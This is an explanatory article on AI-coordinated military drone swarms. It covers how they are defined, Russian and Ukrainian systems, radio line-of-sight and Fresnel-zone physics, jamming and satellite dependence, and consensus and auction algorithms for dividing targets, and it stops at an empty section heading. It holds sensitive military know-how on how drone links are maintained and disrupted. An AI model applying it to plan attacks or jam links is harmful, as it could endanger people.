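# Drone swarms, line-of-sight radio and satellite links: how AI-coordinated drones stay connected and how the connection is broken

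## What a drone swarm is and what its radio links carry

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that use software to coordinate their actions while they carry out a shared task. Armed forces want swarms because one operator can direct several aircraft at once, and because a group that reassigns tasks after losing aircraft can finish a mission that the same aircraft, flying separately, would leave unfinished. Drones use radio to exchange positions and tasks and to communicate with operators, and most navigate with radio signals from GPS or similar satellites. An opponent can interfere with all of these signals.

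The idea of a drone swarm is about twenty years old. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, traces it to experiments at MIT in 2006. These took weeks to plan and used a computer on the ground to feed data to a small number of drones. By 2015, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School could control 50 drones from one ground station, and in 2016 the US military released about 100 small Perdix drones from fighter jets. Swarms came into regular combat use later, in Ukraine, with far fewer drones at a time.

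### Swarms, mass launches and piloted groups

News headlines use "swarm" for any large number of drones in the air, as in ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026). *Drone Swarms* (2026), an essay on the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi, instead defines a swarm by coordination. A hundred drones launched together on pre-programmed routes are a large salvo, but they would be much closer to a swarm if they exchanged information and redistributed targets after losses.

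Mass launches and piloted groups are also often called swarms. In a mass launch, planners give every drone its own route before take-off, and the drones fly without regard to one another. In a piloted group, each drone has a human pilot, and the pilots coordinate with one another. An older article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives the example of a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy, which media reports called a swarm even though people were controlling the aircraft remotely. The three kinds of operation differ in what happens when a drone drops out halfway. In a mass launch the rest carry on as planned, in a piloted group somebody has to notice and send another, and in a swarm the software gives the task to a drone that is still flying.

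Russia launched 433 drones at Ukraine on the night of 31 October to 1 November 2026, 64 of them jet-powered, according to NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026). Its largest single-day raid up to June 2026 involved 948 drones, by the figures in Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026). The main type in such raids is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that Russia now builds itself as the Geran. The launch crew loads a list of waypoints into the basic version, which can then neither report back nor take new instructions, as Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains. Most Gerans still flew to preset coordinates without human control in May 2026, according to Nordsint's *Geraniums in bloom* (2026). Planners vary routes and altitudes and mix in decoys to overload the defence. This works well, but all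 the coordination is planned before take-off, so the raid is a mass launch rather than a swarm.

The case has been less clear-cut since mid-2025. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, a study from a Washington think tank, reports that Russia began fitting Gerans with radio modems that relay traffic from drone to drone, and that by early 2026 all production series had joined the network. Militarnyi's *What is a Mesh Network and Its Role in the Military* says that only some drones carry the modems, typically in mass launches. The modems mostly let a person on the ground watch video and steer. The same article reports software that detects when one Shahed has got past an area's defences and sends others along a similar path with no operator involved. If so, some raids already involve a little swarming, but it cannot be much, since Militarnyi's August essay found no public evidence of hundreds of Shaheds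 redistributing missions after losses.

Drone light shows fall outside the definition of a swarm used here, though they look far more coordinated than anything described above. RUSI describes them as "entirely pre-programmed": each drone follows its own timed track, and if one falls, the picture has a gap. The drones hold formation using precise positions and a common clock, and they need not exchange data. Other sources do count light shows as swarms. Built In's *What Is a Drone Swarm?* lists a display of 10,197 drones over Shenzhen as the largest swarm on record, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023) includes light shows among the simple missions that swarms can already do.

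The definition fits a group of three Ukrainian drones much better. To Vima's *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, a reprint of Wall Street Journal reporting from 2025, describes a common mission that uses software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. An operator gives one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers a zone to search and the command to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the software then decides which bomber releases its bombs and when, adapting if a battery runs low. Three people run the mission, and a Ukrainian officer said it would take nine without the software. The US Air Force tried something similar in 2021 with four bombs that communicated after release to decide which would hit which target, according to Scientific American.

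Not everyone would accept three drones as a swarm. Robert Tollast, a RUSI researcher, told the Journal that many people would expect hundreds of drones moving and reacting together. *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025) has the strictest definition, a group that keeps a shared picture of the situation with no central controller and no lead drone. Bates and Quick had seen no true swarm anywhere. Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of software this definition calls for, and so has a commercial interest in it. Fink and Westlake, who develop such systems themselves, have a commercial interest in a looser definition. Their *NATO Drones* (2026) reports that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, while RUSI holds that Ukraine has not used swarms on any meaningful scale. Both claims can be true, because a mission that uses the software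 need not involve a group of drones that divides up its work. The Ukrainian officer typically flew three drones with the software and knew of groups of up to eight.

Some systems are borderline cases. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly to a designated point without GPS. One operator marks an area on a map, software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group, and the operator takes manual control in the last minutes of the mission. Unless those routes change in flight in response to the other drones, this is what RUSI calls "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation, which needs far fewer pilots but relies on coordination done in advance.

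### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy, meaning how much a drone does without a person, is separate from coordination, though writers often confuse the two. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack of June 2025, 117 small drones took off from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Pilots flew them remotely, and if the signal dropped, software trained on images of bombers took over. Each drone found its target this way without reference to the others, yet Scientific American treats this ability as the point where a group becomes more than a mass launch.

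At the low end of the scale, a pilot steers the drone the whole way. A Geran on a preset route has no pilot, but it makes no decisions either. Target lock is further up the scale. A person picks the target, and onboard software keeps the drone aimed at it. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a demonstration by the company Auterion on a Maryland farm. The operator selected five spots on the image of a tank and pressed one button, and five drones then flew the last 200 metres on their own, each locked onto its own patch of pixels. Swarmer's software goes further. The operator sets the mission and the area, and the drones divide the work among themselves. JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power centre, expects in *Defining the Swarm* that a person will operate the swarm as a whole, perhaps without being able to control individual drones.

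CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured Russian V2U drones found no components for an operator link, and that the drones appear to select their own targets. They fly in groups of seven or eight. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist cited by Espreso, their cameras track the other members of the group, and when one disappears the rest begin evasive manoeuvres. This is a crude form of mutual adjustment by software, with no radio link at all.

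Jamming pushes designers to build drones that are higher on this scale. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* notes that drones in Ukraine take over more of the targeting as electronic warfare cuts them off from their pilots.

### The three radio dependences

The control link carries commands from the operators to the drones, and sends back video and readings such as position, speed and battery level. According to Hinz (2026) in *Networking the Shahed*, this two-way link separates a weapon that an operator can steer onto a moving target from one that can only hit fixed coordinates. Steering commands need at most a few tens of kilobits a second, while compressed high-definition video takes several megabits. For live piloting, the delay must also be short. A drone at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, so with a lag of half a second the pilot sees the view from about 14 metres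 behind the drone's current position.

Sending a drone new target coordinates requires far less from its connection. In 2023, a Shahed-type drone that attacked a merchant ship carried a SIM card that Iran had installed for the Iridium satellite phone network. According to the analysis published on Luftlage, such a low-bandwidth connection could carry basic status reports or a new target position. Russia has put mobile-phone modems on most Gerans, but Hinz found no evidence of sustained live piloting over them, which would need a stable, fast connection with little delay.

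The inter-drone link carries each drone's position, heading, detections and chosen target to the rest of the swarm. These messages are short. A drone that sends 50 bytes five times a second transmits 2,000 bits a second, and ten such drones transmit 20 kilobits a second, about 1/250 of the data rate of a 5-megabit-per-second video stream. A message that assigns a target can usually arrive a second late without harm, but drones flying close together need one another's positions within a fraction of a second. The total traffic still matters because the drones share a radio channel. The officer told the Journal that, at one stage, drones running Swarmer's software exchanged so much information that they overloaded the network. How the traffic grows with the size of the swarm depends on the coordination method.

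Many of these links run over a mesh network, in which every member can pass on messages for the others. If one drone is lost, messages take another route if enough drones remain within range. The modems on Russian drones cost around $7,000 each and can span 100 km or more, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025). A mesh only carries data, and on most Gerans that have one, that data is a pilot's video and commands. The control link and the link between drones therefore use the same radio, so a fault or a jammer that stops one stops both.

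A drone using satellite navigation receives signals but sends none. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit, and the receiver works out its position from the differences in arrival time. The signals carry very little data, 50 bits a second in the original civilian GPS signal. They take about 0.07 seconds to arrive, which the calculation allows for, but their timing has to be extremely exact because radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second. The same signals supply a common clock, which many radios use to change frequency in step. Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position using motion sensors, whose errors add up over the flight, or by matching camera images to a map.

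Jamming means transmitting interference so that a receiver cannot make out the wanted signal. Because it affects the receiver, a jammer near the drone can drown out the commands, and one near the ground station can drown out the video. Satellite navigation signals are especially vulnerable because they travel some 20,000 km and are very faint when they reach the drone. A drone that relies on them can therefore be disrupted by radio attack even if it has no control link. CSIS cites a Ukrainian Air Force official's claim in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks, a figure that includes the effect of spoofing (sending false navigation signals).

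| Type of operation | Control link in flight | Inter-drone link | Satellite navigation | Swarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones each flown by a pilot | Continuous, with video | None | Helpful | No |
| Gerans on preset routes | None | None | Main means of navigation | No |
| Gerans with mesh modems | Video and commands | Relays the operator's traffic | Main means of navigation | Only if software reroutes them |
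| Light show | Start and stop commands | None needed | Essential, also for timing | No |
| Swarmer's group of three | Search zone and command to engage | Routes and division of tasks | Helpful | Yes, a small one |
| V2U group | None | None; cameras instead | Can fly without it | In a crude form |

### The argument about satellites

A common line of reasoning leads from these dependences to satellites, and then to weapons against satellites. It has five premises:

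1. Swarms need communication.
2. Their ordinary radio links need line of sight, a path between two antennas that neither the ground nor an obstacle blocks.
3. Terrain, distance or jamming can cut those links, and the backups are fragile.
4. Satellite links remove this weakness.
5. Attacks on satellites bring it back.

A Hoover Institution note strongly supports the opening premise, arguing that the less humans intervene, the more a mission depends on the drones' ability to coordinate, and so on reliable communication between them. The V2U is a counterexample, as is a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which drones shared out objectives under jamming "with minimal communication", as OODA Loop reported. The argument depends on how much communication a swarm needs, how often, and what it can still do during a gap.

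Whether a swarm can maintain line of sight and backup links depends on the distance it must cover and the number of drones it has. Hinz estimates that most operator-controlled attack drones can fly several tens of kilometres from the operator without a relay. Relays extend that range, but each one is another aircraft that the enemy can shoot down, and a mesh network with too few drones can't keep them connected.

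Experts disagree most openly about satellite links. Hinz expects low-orbit constellations, networks of hundreds or thousands of satellites such as Starlink, to offer potentially sturdier connections than a mesh. The Hoover note says satellite signals are easier to jam because they travel so far that they arrive relatively weak. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "weakness" in the fourth premise, which covers both blocked paths and jamming. A satellite overhead may get a signal past a hill between two antennas but help much less against a jammer.

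Destroying satellites and jamming them differ in cost and likelihood of success. A drone can also lose its satellite link without any attack, because the network's owner can restrict the service or the network can break down by itself.

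## Why drone radios need a clear path

Most drones send video at frequencies of a few gigahertz, or billions of cycles a second. *Study of wireless communication links in the C-band and S-band* (Angelopoulou, 2026), a master's thesis on the V-BAT reconnaissance drone, describes a common split in which commands and status reports use 2 to 4 GHz, while video and other bulky data use 4 to 8 GHz. At 2.4 GHz, which many cheap drones share with Wi-Fi, the wavelength is 12.5 cm. A simple antenna works well at about a quarter of that length, or 3 cm, which fits on any drone. These bands also have room for the channels several megahertz wide that high-definition video needs.

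Radio waves bend a little around the edge of an obstacle, an effect called diffraction, but short waves bend less than long ones. A hill is thousands of times larger than a 12.5 cm wave, so it leaves a deep radio shadow behind it, where little of the signal arrives. Soil, rock and concrete also absorb or reflect most of the signal that hits them, so little passes through a hill or a concrete building.

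### What "line of sight" means

In aviation rules, "line of sight" usually refers to eyesight. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, defines a visual line-of-sight flight in its *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS) Concept of Operations for International IFR Operations* (2017) as one in which the pilot or an observer keeps "direct unaided visual contact" with the aircraft. The US rule for small drones, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Visual line of sight aircraft operation* (2022), allows no visual aid except corrective lenses. The human eye resolves about a sixtieth of a degree, so a drone 30 cm across shrinks to a dot at roughly 1 km, but its radio may work at about 20 km. A flight "beyond visual line of sight" can therefore have a clear radio path, and fog that hides a drone from its pilot barely affects a 2.4 GHz signal.

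Radio line of sight also has more than one official meaning. ITU's *Characteristics of unmanned aircraft systems and spectrum requirements* (2009), from the UN's telecommunications agency, uses the term for a direct link between aircraft and control station. ICAO also includes links through a ground network, if the extra delay is small. By that definition, a pilot in a distant city is within radio line of sight when connected by cable to a mast near the drone, though whether the radio signal gets through depends only on the path between the mast and the drone.

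### The radio horizon

Over perfectly smooth ground, the curve of the Earth sets the limit. A straight line from an antenna at height h touches the surface at a distance of about √(2ah), where a is the Earth's radius. Air thins with height, which bends radio waves slightly downward and lets them reach a little further than a straight line would. Engineers allow for this by pretending that the Earth is larger than it is. ITU's *Propagation by diffraction* (2025) suggests a radius of 8,500 km where no local data exist, against a true radius of about 6,370 km. Adding the distances for the two antennas gives the radio horizon:

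d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

with d in kilometres and both heights in metres.

A 10 m mast and a drone at 100 m can reach each other over 4.12 × (3.16 + 10), or about 54 km. If the drone descends to 10 m, the distance falls to about 26 km. Two drones at 100 m have a clear path of about 82 km, so drones in a high-flying swarm can stay in contact with one another well after losing the ground station. The constant is smaller for eyesight. The engineering site RF Cafe gives 1.06 for optical search and 1.23 for radar, with distance in nautical miles and height in feet, which would put the visible horizon in the first example at about 47 km.

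Because of the square roots, each extra metre of height adds less range than the one before. Raising the drone from 100 m to 400 m adds 41 km, but the next 300 m adds only about 27 km. Height is still far easier to gain in the air than on the ground. Replacing the 10 m mast with a 40 m one would add 13 km and give the enemy a much more visible target.

### How distance weakens a clear signal

A signal that meets no obstacle still spreads out as it travels. At twice the distance the same power covers four times the area, so the receiving antenna collects a quarter as much. ITU's *Calculation of free-space attenuation* (2024) gives the loss between two antennas that radiate equally in all directions:

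L = 32.4 + 20 log₁₀ f + 20 log₁₀ d

The frequency f is in megahertz, the distance d in kilometres and the loss L in decibels, a scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten. For 2.4 GHz over 10 km, the sum is 32.4 + 67.6 + 20, or 120 dB, which means the receiver gets a millionth of a millionth of the transmitted power. Doubling the distance adds 6 dB, and at the 54 km horizon the loss is about 135 dB.

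The frequency term comes from the receiving antenna, since empty space does not absorb high frequencies more than low ones. An antenna that receives equally from all directions collects power from an area of λ²/4π, where λ is the wavelength. That area is about 12 cm² at 2.4 GHz and a hundred times as large at 240 MHz. A dish or panel at the ground station can make up the difference by collecting power from a larger area, but it then has to point at the drone. The V-BAT's ground radio points its beam electronically and covers a 90-degree sector, according to Angelopoulou.

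For small drones, this weakening usually limits range before the horizon does. NATO's drone classes, as Angelopoulou lists them, show how large the gap is. The last column applies the horizon formula to a 10 m mast and a drone at its maximum normal altitude.

| NATO class | Normal altitude, up to | Normal mission radius | Radio horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 60 m | 5 km | 45 km |
| Mini (under 15 kg) | 900 m | 25 km | 140 km |
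| Small (over 15 kg) | 1,500 m | 50 km | 175 km |
| Tactical (150–600 kg) | 5,500 m | 200 km | 320 km |

Batteries, weak transmitters and small antennas explain part of the gap. Drones also spend much of their time far below these altitudes, over uneven ground.

### The space around the path

A radio link needs more than a thin clear line. Some of the wave's energy travels slightly to the side of the direct path and arrives a moment later. Where this detour is shorter than half a wavelength, about 6 cm at 2.4 GHz, it mostly strengthens the direct signal. All such detours together fill a long, cigar-shaped volume between the two antennas called the first Fresnel zone. Its radius in metres at any point along the path is

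F₁ = 17.3 √(d₁d₂ / fd)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the two ends and d is the whole path, all in kilometres, with f now in gigahertz. Halfway along the 10 km link at 2.4 GHz, the radius is about 18 m. Anything that reaches into this zone can take power from the link, even if someone with a telescope would have an unbroken view of the drone. Full signal strength requires a clear space of at least 60% of the radius, according to ITU's *Propagation data and prediction methods* (2021), which makes 11 m here.

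This requirement shortens the distances worked out above. At the horizon the direct line grazes the ground, so the lower half of the zone is blocked. A 10 m mast and a drone at 100 m keep the 60% margin only out to about 35 km. At their horizon, 54 km apart, ITU's formula for a smooth Earth gives a further loss of about 16 dB, which leaves a fortieth of the power that would arrive without the ground in the way. The next 10 km add about 12 dB of loss. The signal therefore fades rapidly beyond the horizon rather than stopping there, and a strong transmitter can still reach some way past it.

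A developer at the drone company WarBirds of Ukraine put the reach of radio guidance at about 30 km in 2025, in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine is deploying new drones to target Russian armor beyond radio horizon*. That is roughly in line with the 35 km figure, but the match is partly luck, since transmitter power, flying height and terrain differ from one flight to the next.

### Hills, trees and the last seconds of a dive

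On smooth ground, a drone 20 km from a 10 m mast is in view of it once it reaches a height of 3 m. If a 50 m hill stands 5 km from the mast, the drone has to climb to nearly 190 m before the direct line clears the summit, and higher still to clear the Fresnel zone. Hills near the operator are especially damaging because they block a wide angle of sky.

Some of the signal bends over the top of an obstacle. The ITU gives an approximate loss of 20h/F₁ + 10 dB for average terrain, where h is how far the obstacle rises above the direct line. A hill rising 20 m above the line, halfway along the 10 km link, weakens a 2.4 GHz signal by about 33 dB. The drone's signal is then as weak as it would be over more than 400 km of open air.

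Range in the field varies widely with terrain. Martynas Antanaitis, a product manager at the drone maker RSI Europe, says that the company's antenna on a 10 m mast reaches up to 25 km in open terrain, but that 3 to 5 km is realistic in Lithuania's forested, hilly and partly built-up landscape. He estimates that a single hill cuts the range by 20 to 80%, and that wooded slopes are worse than bare rock. RSI sells airborne repeaters as the remedy, so it has an interest in making masts look bad, but the figures are plausible given the losses above. Antanaitis also says that a hill does less harm near the target than near the antenna, and attributes this to the atmosphere. The difference in height is a simpler explanation. By the formula, an obstacle of a given height above the line causes the same loss near either end, but the drone is usually much higher than the mast, so a hill near the drone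 seldom reaches the line.

That advantage disappears when the drone dives. The radio path from a distant mast is almost horizontal, so a row of 15 m trees just in front of the target hides nearly everything below the treetops. A drone diving at 10 degrees and 100 km/h spends its last three seconds below that height. At 30 km, the Earth's curvature hides the last 17 m even without trees. The pilot loses the picture without any jamming, just when small corrections matter most.

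One solution is for software to take over before the drone descends. WarBirds told the Kyiv Independent that its software can do this 3 km from the target at an altitude of 800 m, where the radio horizon from a 10 m mast is about 130 km. The pilot needs the link until then, and the attack may fail if it drops too early, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. Another solution is to fly a repeater. Antanaitis says that if a 50 m obstacle blocks the link, raising the repeater to 55 m solves the problem. If the obstacle stood midway along a 10 km link, the extra 5 m would restore the direct line but not the full Fresnel margin, so a careful crew would fly the repeater higher. The repeater needs its own drone and operator, and one carried by a small quadcopter can hover for about 20 minutes.

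Pilots can also check in advance how the terrain will affect their signal. UNITED24 Media reports that in May 2026 a Ukrainian planning app added a tool that predicts where a particular DJI drone will keep a stable signal, based on the pilot's position and the surrounding ground.

The same obstacles can block links between drones in a swarm. Two drones flying at 10 m have a radio horizon of 26 km, far more than the spacing most groups would use, but a ridge between them can block their link even when they are 1 km apart. Drones that fly low to avoid radar therefore risk losing both their control link and their links to each other.

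### Lower frequencies and the case of shortwave

Longer waves get past obstacles much better. At 240 MHz, a tenth of 2.4 GHz, the hill that weakened the signal by 33 dB weakens it by only 17 dB. Beyond the horizon, the ITU's formula gives a loss of about 1.2 dB per kilometre at 2.4 GHz and 0.3 dB at 30 MHz. But a quarter-wave antenna for 240 MHz is 31 cm long, compared with 3 cm for 2.4 GHz, and the lower bands have less room for wide channels.

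Shortwave radio, between 3 and 30 MHz, is the extreme case of this trade-off. Its waves can return to Earth from the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere, hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Shortwave can therefore be used to control a drone without line of sight, even behind hills or beyond the horizon.

The first obstacle to using shortwave is antenna length. A quarter of a wavelength is 2.5 m at the highest shortwave frequencies and 25 m at the lowest. At 5 MHz, a 30 cm whip on a small drone is only one two-hundredth of a wavelength long, and nearly all the transmitter's power would be lost as heat. A large fixed-wing drone could trail a wire, but this is hardly practical for a quadcopter flying among trees.

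Data rate is the harder limit. A traditional shortwave voice channel is 3 kHz wide. A channel's maximum data rate is its bandwidth multiplied by log₂(1 + S/N), where S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. With a signal a hundred times stronger than the noise, 3 kHz carries at most 20 kbit/s, and real equipment achieves less. The 5-megabit video stream from the previous section would need about 750 kHz under the same conditions, or 250 such channels. Shortwave users around the world share 27 MHz, and their signals carry far enough to interfere with one another.

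Commands need far less. The ITU estimated about 12 kbit/s for command and control of one drone at low altitude. A new target position or an order to return would easily fit on shortwave, but position updates for a swarm of ten, at 20 kbit/s, would use up the channel's theoretical capacity.

The ionosphere also changes with the time of day and the activity of the sun, so a frequency that works at noon may fail at night. There can also be a ring with no reception between the area the signal reaches along the ground and the place where it first comes back down. These faults are tolerable in a link that carries an occasional order, so armed forces keep shortwave as a fallback. Drones that have to avoid each other several times a second could not depend on it.

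### How much of the limit is a choice

The argument's second premise is that ordinary swarm links need line of sight, which is due partly to physics and partly to several design decisions. Radio waves a few centimetres long hardly bend around hills, and the Earth is round, so software cannot remove the physical limit.

Designers can make a link tolerate more signal loss by choosing a lower data rate. A receiver needs roughly the same energy for each bit, so a link that carries 20 kbit/s of positions instead of 5 Mbit/s of video can work with 1/250 of the power. That 24 dB reduction is enough to offset most of the loss from the 20 m hill, even at 2.4 GHz.

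Frequency and antenna size can change the result even more. At 240 MHz the free-space loss over 10 km is 100 dB, and the hill raises it to 117 dB. With equally efficient antennas, the 240 MHz signal behind the hill is still stronger than a 2.4 GHz signal with no hill. A swarm that sends only short messages and has room for 31 cm antennas could therefore stay connected across ground that would cut off video. Several ridges in a row, or 100 km of the Earth's curve, would break this link too.

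The remaining choice is how high to fly, and enemy air defences limit it. A drone at 800 m has a clear path almost everywhere within its range, but air defences can see it from just as far away. A cable avoids this trade-off. Drones that trail optical fibre keep their signal behind barriers, as Robert Tollast of RUSI points out, but WarBirds put their reach at about 20 km in 2025. The fibre also connects each drone to its pilot rather than to the other drones.

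Live video from a small drone near the ground almost always needs a clear radio path. The short messages that drones use to coordinate need one mainly because designers send them over the same gigahertz radios as the video.

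## What coordination needs from the network

The number of drones that must receive a coordination message depends on the task. A drone that only has to keep its place in a group needs information about a few neighbours. To agree on a single value, such as the time of an attack, or to divide up targets, the drones need links that connect the whole group.

### Flocking by local rules

The simplest method comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting every bird's path. He gave each simulated bird three rules, in order of priority:

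1. Steer away from neighbours that are too close.
2. Match the neighbours' speed and direction.
3. Stay near the neighbours.

Each bird applies the same rules and responds only to the birds around it. The flock's movement results from many birds doing this at once, without a leader or an overall plan.

Reynolds's program could look up the neighbours' positions in the computer's memory. Drones usually get them by radio, although the Russian V2U appears to use cameras instead. A flocking message contains the sender's position and velocity, which fit easily into 50 bytes.

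How fresh the message must be depends on how the drones move relative to each other. If two drones fly towards each other at 100 km/h each, the distance between them shrinks by 11 m in a fifth of a second, so a message with that delay is already out of date. If they fly side by side at the same speed, the same delay hardly matters. The second rule therefore makes the first one easier to follow. It also helps with lost messages, because a drone can assume that a silent neighbour has kept its last known course. If the neighbour turns sharply, accelerating sideways at 10 m/s², the assumed position is 5 m off after one second.

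Flocking also suits large groups. Reynolds noted that herring migrate in schools up to 17 miles long, which suggested to him that each animal pays attention to only a few others. His program compared every bird with every other, so the computing work grew with the square of the flock's size. Radio traffic between drones can grow the same way if each drone needs information about the entire group, but it grows more slowly if each needs information only about its neighbours.

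The three rules keep drones together and apart from each other, but they contain no destination and no target.

### Agreement on a shared value

Suppose that six drones have each estimated how far along a road an enemy vehicle is, and that they need one common figure. They could send all six estimates to a leader, but the group would then depend on that leader. A consensus algorithm does without one. Each drone repeatedly compares its value with those of its neighbours, meaning the drones it has a direct link to, and moves towards them:

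new xᵢ = xᵢ + ε × (sum of xⱼ − xᵢ over all neighbours j)

Here xᵢ is the drone's own value, xⱼ is a neighbour's, and ε is the step size. With a step size of 0.25, a drone at 10 m whose neighbours are at 16 m and 22 m moves to 10 + 0.25 × (6 + 12) = 14.5 m. The step size has to be less than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any drone has, because larger steps can make the values swing back and forth forever.

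Each message contains a single number. No drone has to know all the estimates, or even how many drones there are. If links work equally in both directions, the drone at one end of a link subtracts from its value whatever the drone at the other end adds, so the total stays the same. The group therefore settles on the average of the starting values, which is 25 m for estimates of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 m.

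The method depends on every drone following the rule. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) points out that if one drone never changes its value, the others all end up adopting it. Two such drones with different values prevent agreement. A single drone with a stuck sensor could mislead the whole group even if every link works.

### How quickly a network agrees

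How fast the drones reach agreement depends on the pattern of links between them. *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (Olfati-Saber and Murray, 2004) ties this speed to a number called algebraic connectivity, written λ₂. This number is an eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a table with one row and one column for each drone. The table has each drone's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 wherever two drones have a link, and 0 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which different patterns of disagreement fade.

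The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 and belongs to the pattern in which all drones hold the same value, so there is no disagreement to fade. The second smallest, λ₂, belongs to the disagreement that fades most slowly. In a line of drones, this is a gradual slope from low values at one end to high values at the other. Neighbours differ only slightly, so each correction is small. Overall disagreement shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₂t), where t is time in seconds.

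For n drones in a line, λ₂ is 2 − 2cos(π/n), which gives 0.27 for six drones. In a ring it is 2 − 2cos(2π/n), or 1.0 for six, and in a fully connected group it equals n, or 6. The table also includes a star, in which five drones link only to the sixth. It assumes a gain of 1, meaning that a drone whose only neighbour is 10 m ahead starts changing its value at 10 m per second. The times to agree assume no delay.

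| Six drones | Links | λ₂ | Time until 1% of the disagreement is left | λmax | Delay limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 5 | 0.27 | 17 s | 3.73 | 0.42 s |
| Star | 5 | 1.0 | 4.6 s | 6 | 0.26 s |
| Ring | 6 | 1.0 | 4.6 s | 4 | 0.39 s |
| Fully connected | 15 | 6.0 | 0.8 s | 6 | 0.26 s |

Closing the line into a ring takes one extra link and makes agreement almost four times as fast. Lengthening the line slows agreement. A line of 60 drones has a λ₂ of about 0.0027 and would need 28 minutes to reach the agreement that a line of six reaches in 17 seconds. This is awkward for a swarm that has to reach past hills or over the horizon, because a chain of relays covers the most distance per drone but is also the slowest pattern to reach agreement.

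A few long links make agreement much faster. Olfati-Saber and colleagues simulated 100 nodes with 300 links. When some of the links were random shortcuts across the network, the nodes reached agreement about 22 times as fast as when all links were between nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour network needed 1,000 links to reach a similar speed. In a swarm, a drone flying well above the rest could provide such shortcuts, but it would be easier to detect and would use more of the shared radio channel.

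### Why dense networks tolerate less delay

A drone that receives old values keeps correcting an error that the group has already removed, so it overshoots. The others then correct the overshoot, again too late. If the delay is short, these swings die out, but beyond a certain limit they grow. For a delay of τ seconds on every link, the group settles only if

τ < π / (2λmax)

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the same table. For six drones, the limit is 0.42 seconds in a line, 0.39 in a ring and 0.26 when fully connected. Dense links lower the limit because a drone with five neighbours adds up five differences at once. It reacts more strongly than a drone with one or two neighbours and overshoots further.

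Olfati-Saber and colleagues conclude that engineers should avoid nodes with very many links. The star supports this advice because it reaches agreement no faster than the ring, tolerates as little delay as the fully connected group, and leaves every remaining drone disconnected if the central one is lost. The advice is less convincing for the fully connected group, since lowering the gain raises the delay limit in proportion. At a gain of 0.62, the fully connected group tolerates the same 0.42 seconds of delay as the line, and without delay it would still reach agreement about 14 times as fast as the line.

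A quarter of a second is more than enough time for a message to travel directly from one drone to another. But formation flying needs quicker corrections, and at a gain of 5 the limit for the fully connected group drops to about 0.05 seconds. A message can easily take longer than that if several drones relay it or the sender has to repeat it because of interference.

Extra information can also destabilize a formation when the drones' momentum matters. In one simulation described by Olfati-Saber and colleagues, the vehicles reacted to one another with a delay but their formation remained stable until one vehicle began to use its position relative to another that it had previously ignored.

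The delay limit applies when each drone compares its neighbours' old values with its own value from the same earlier moment. If it uses its own current value instead, the simple averaging rule still settles however long the delay is, but more slowly, and the result may no longer be the exact average. This would seldom matter for a rough rendezvous point, so designers can often give up some precision to tolerate longer delays.

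### Dividing targets by auction

Averaging is no use for dividing up targets, since halfway between two targets there may be nothing to hit. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, combined an auction with a consensus routine. The simpler of their two methods assigns one target to each drone and works roughly as follows:

1. Each drone scores the targets, for example by how soon it could reach them and whether it carries a suitable bomb. It bids its score on the best target for which it can beat the highest bid it knows of.
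2. It sends its neighbours a list with the highest known bid for each target and, to settle ties, the bidder's identity.
3. Each neighbour compares this list with its own and keeps the higher bid for every target.
4. A drone that has been outbid gives up the target and starts again.

The auction ends when the lists stop changing. In the more general method, each drone bids on a bundle of targets that it would attack one after another.

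Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scores, both methods end with no two drones assigned to the same target. This holds even if the drones have different information about the situation, because they only have to agree on the bids. The assignment may not be the best possible. Suppose drone A scores 10 for a bridge and 9 for a truck, while drone B scores 9 for the bridge and 1 for the truck. A wins the bridge and B is left with the truck, for a total of 11. If they swapped, the total would be 18. Choi and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the total can fall below the best possible.

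The lists are longer than flocking messages but still small. At 10 bytes per target, a list of 20 targets takes 200 bytes. A bid from one end of a line of six drones reaches the other end after five rounds of messages, or one second at five rounds a second. The averaging rule takes 17 seconds on the same line at unit gain. The auction is faster because drones pass the highest bid along unchanged, whereas averaging moves each value only part of the way. If the bid prompts new bids, those must travel along the line too.

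Radio messages seldom arrive in synchronized rounds. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) builds on a version of the auction for networks where messages arrive asynchronously.

### When one relay is lost

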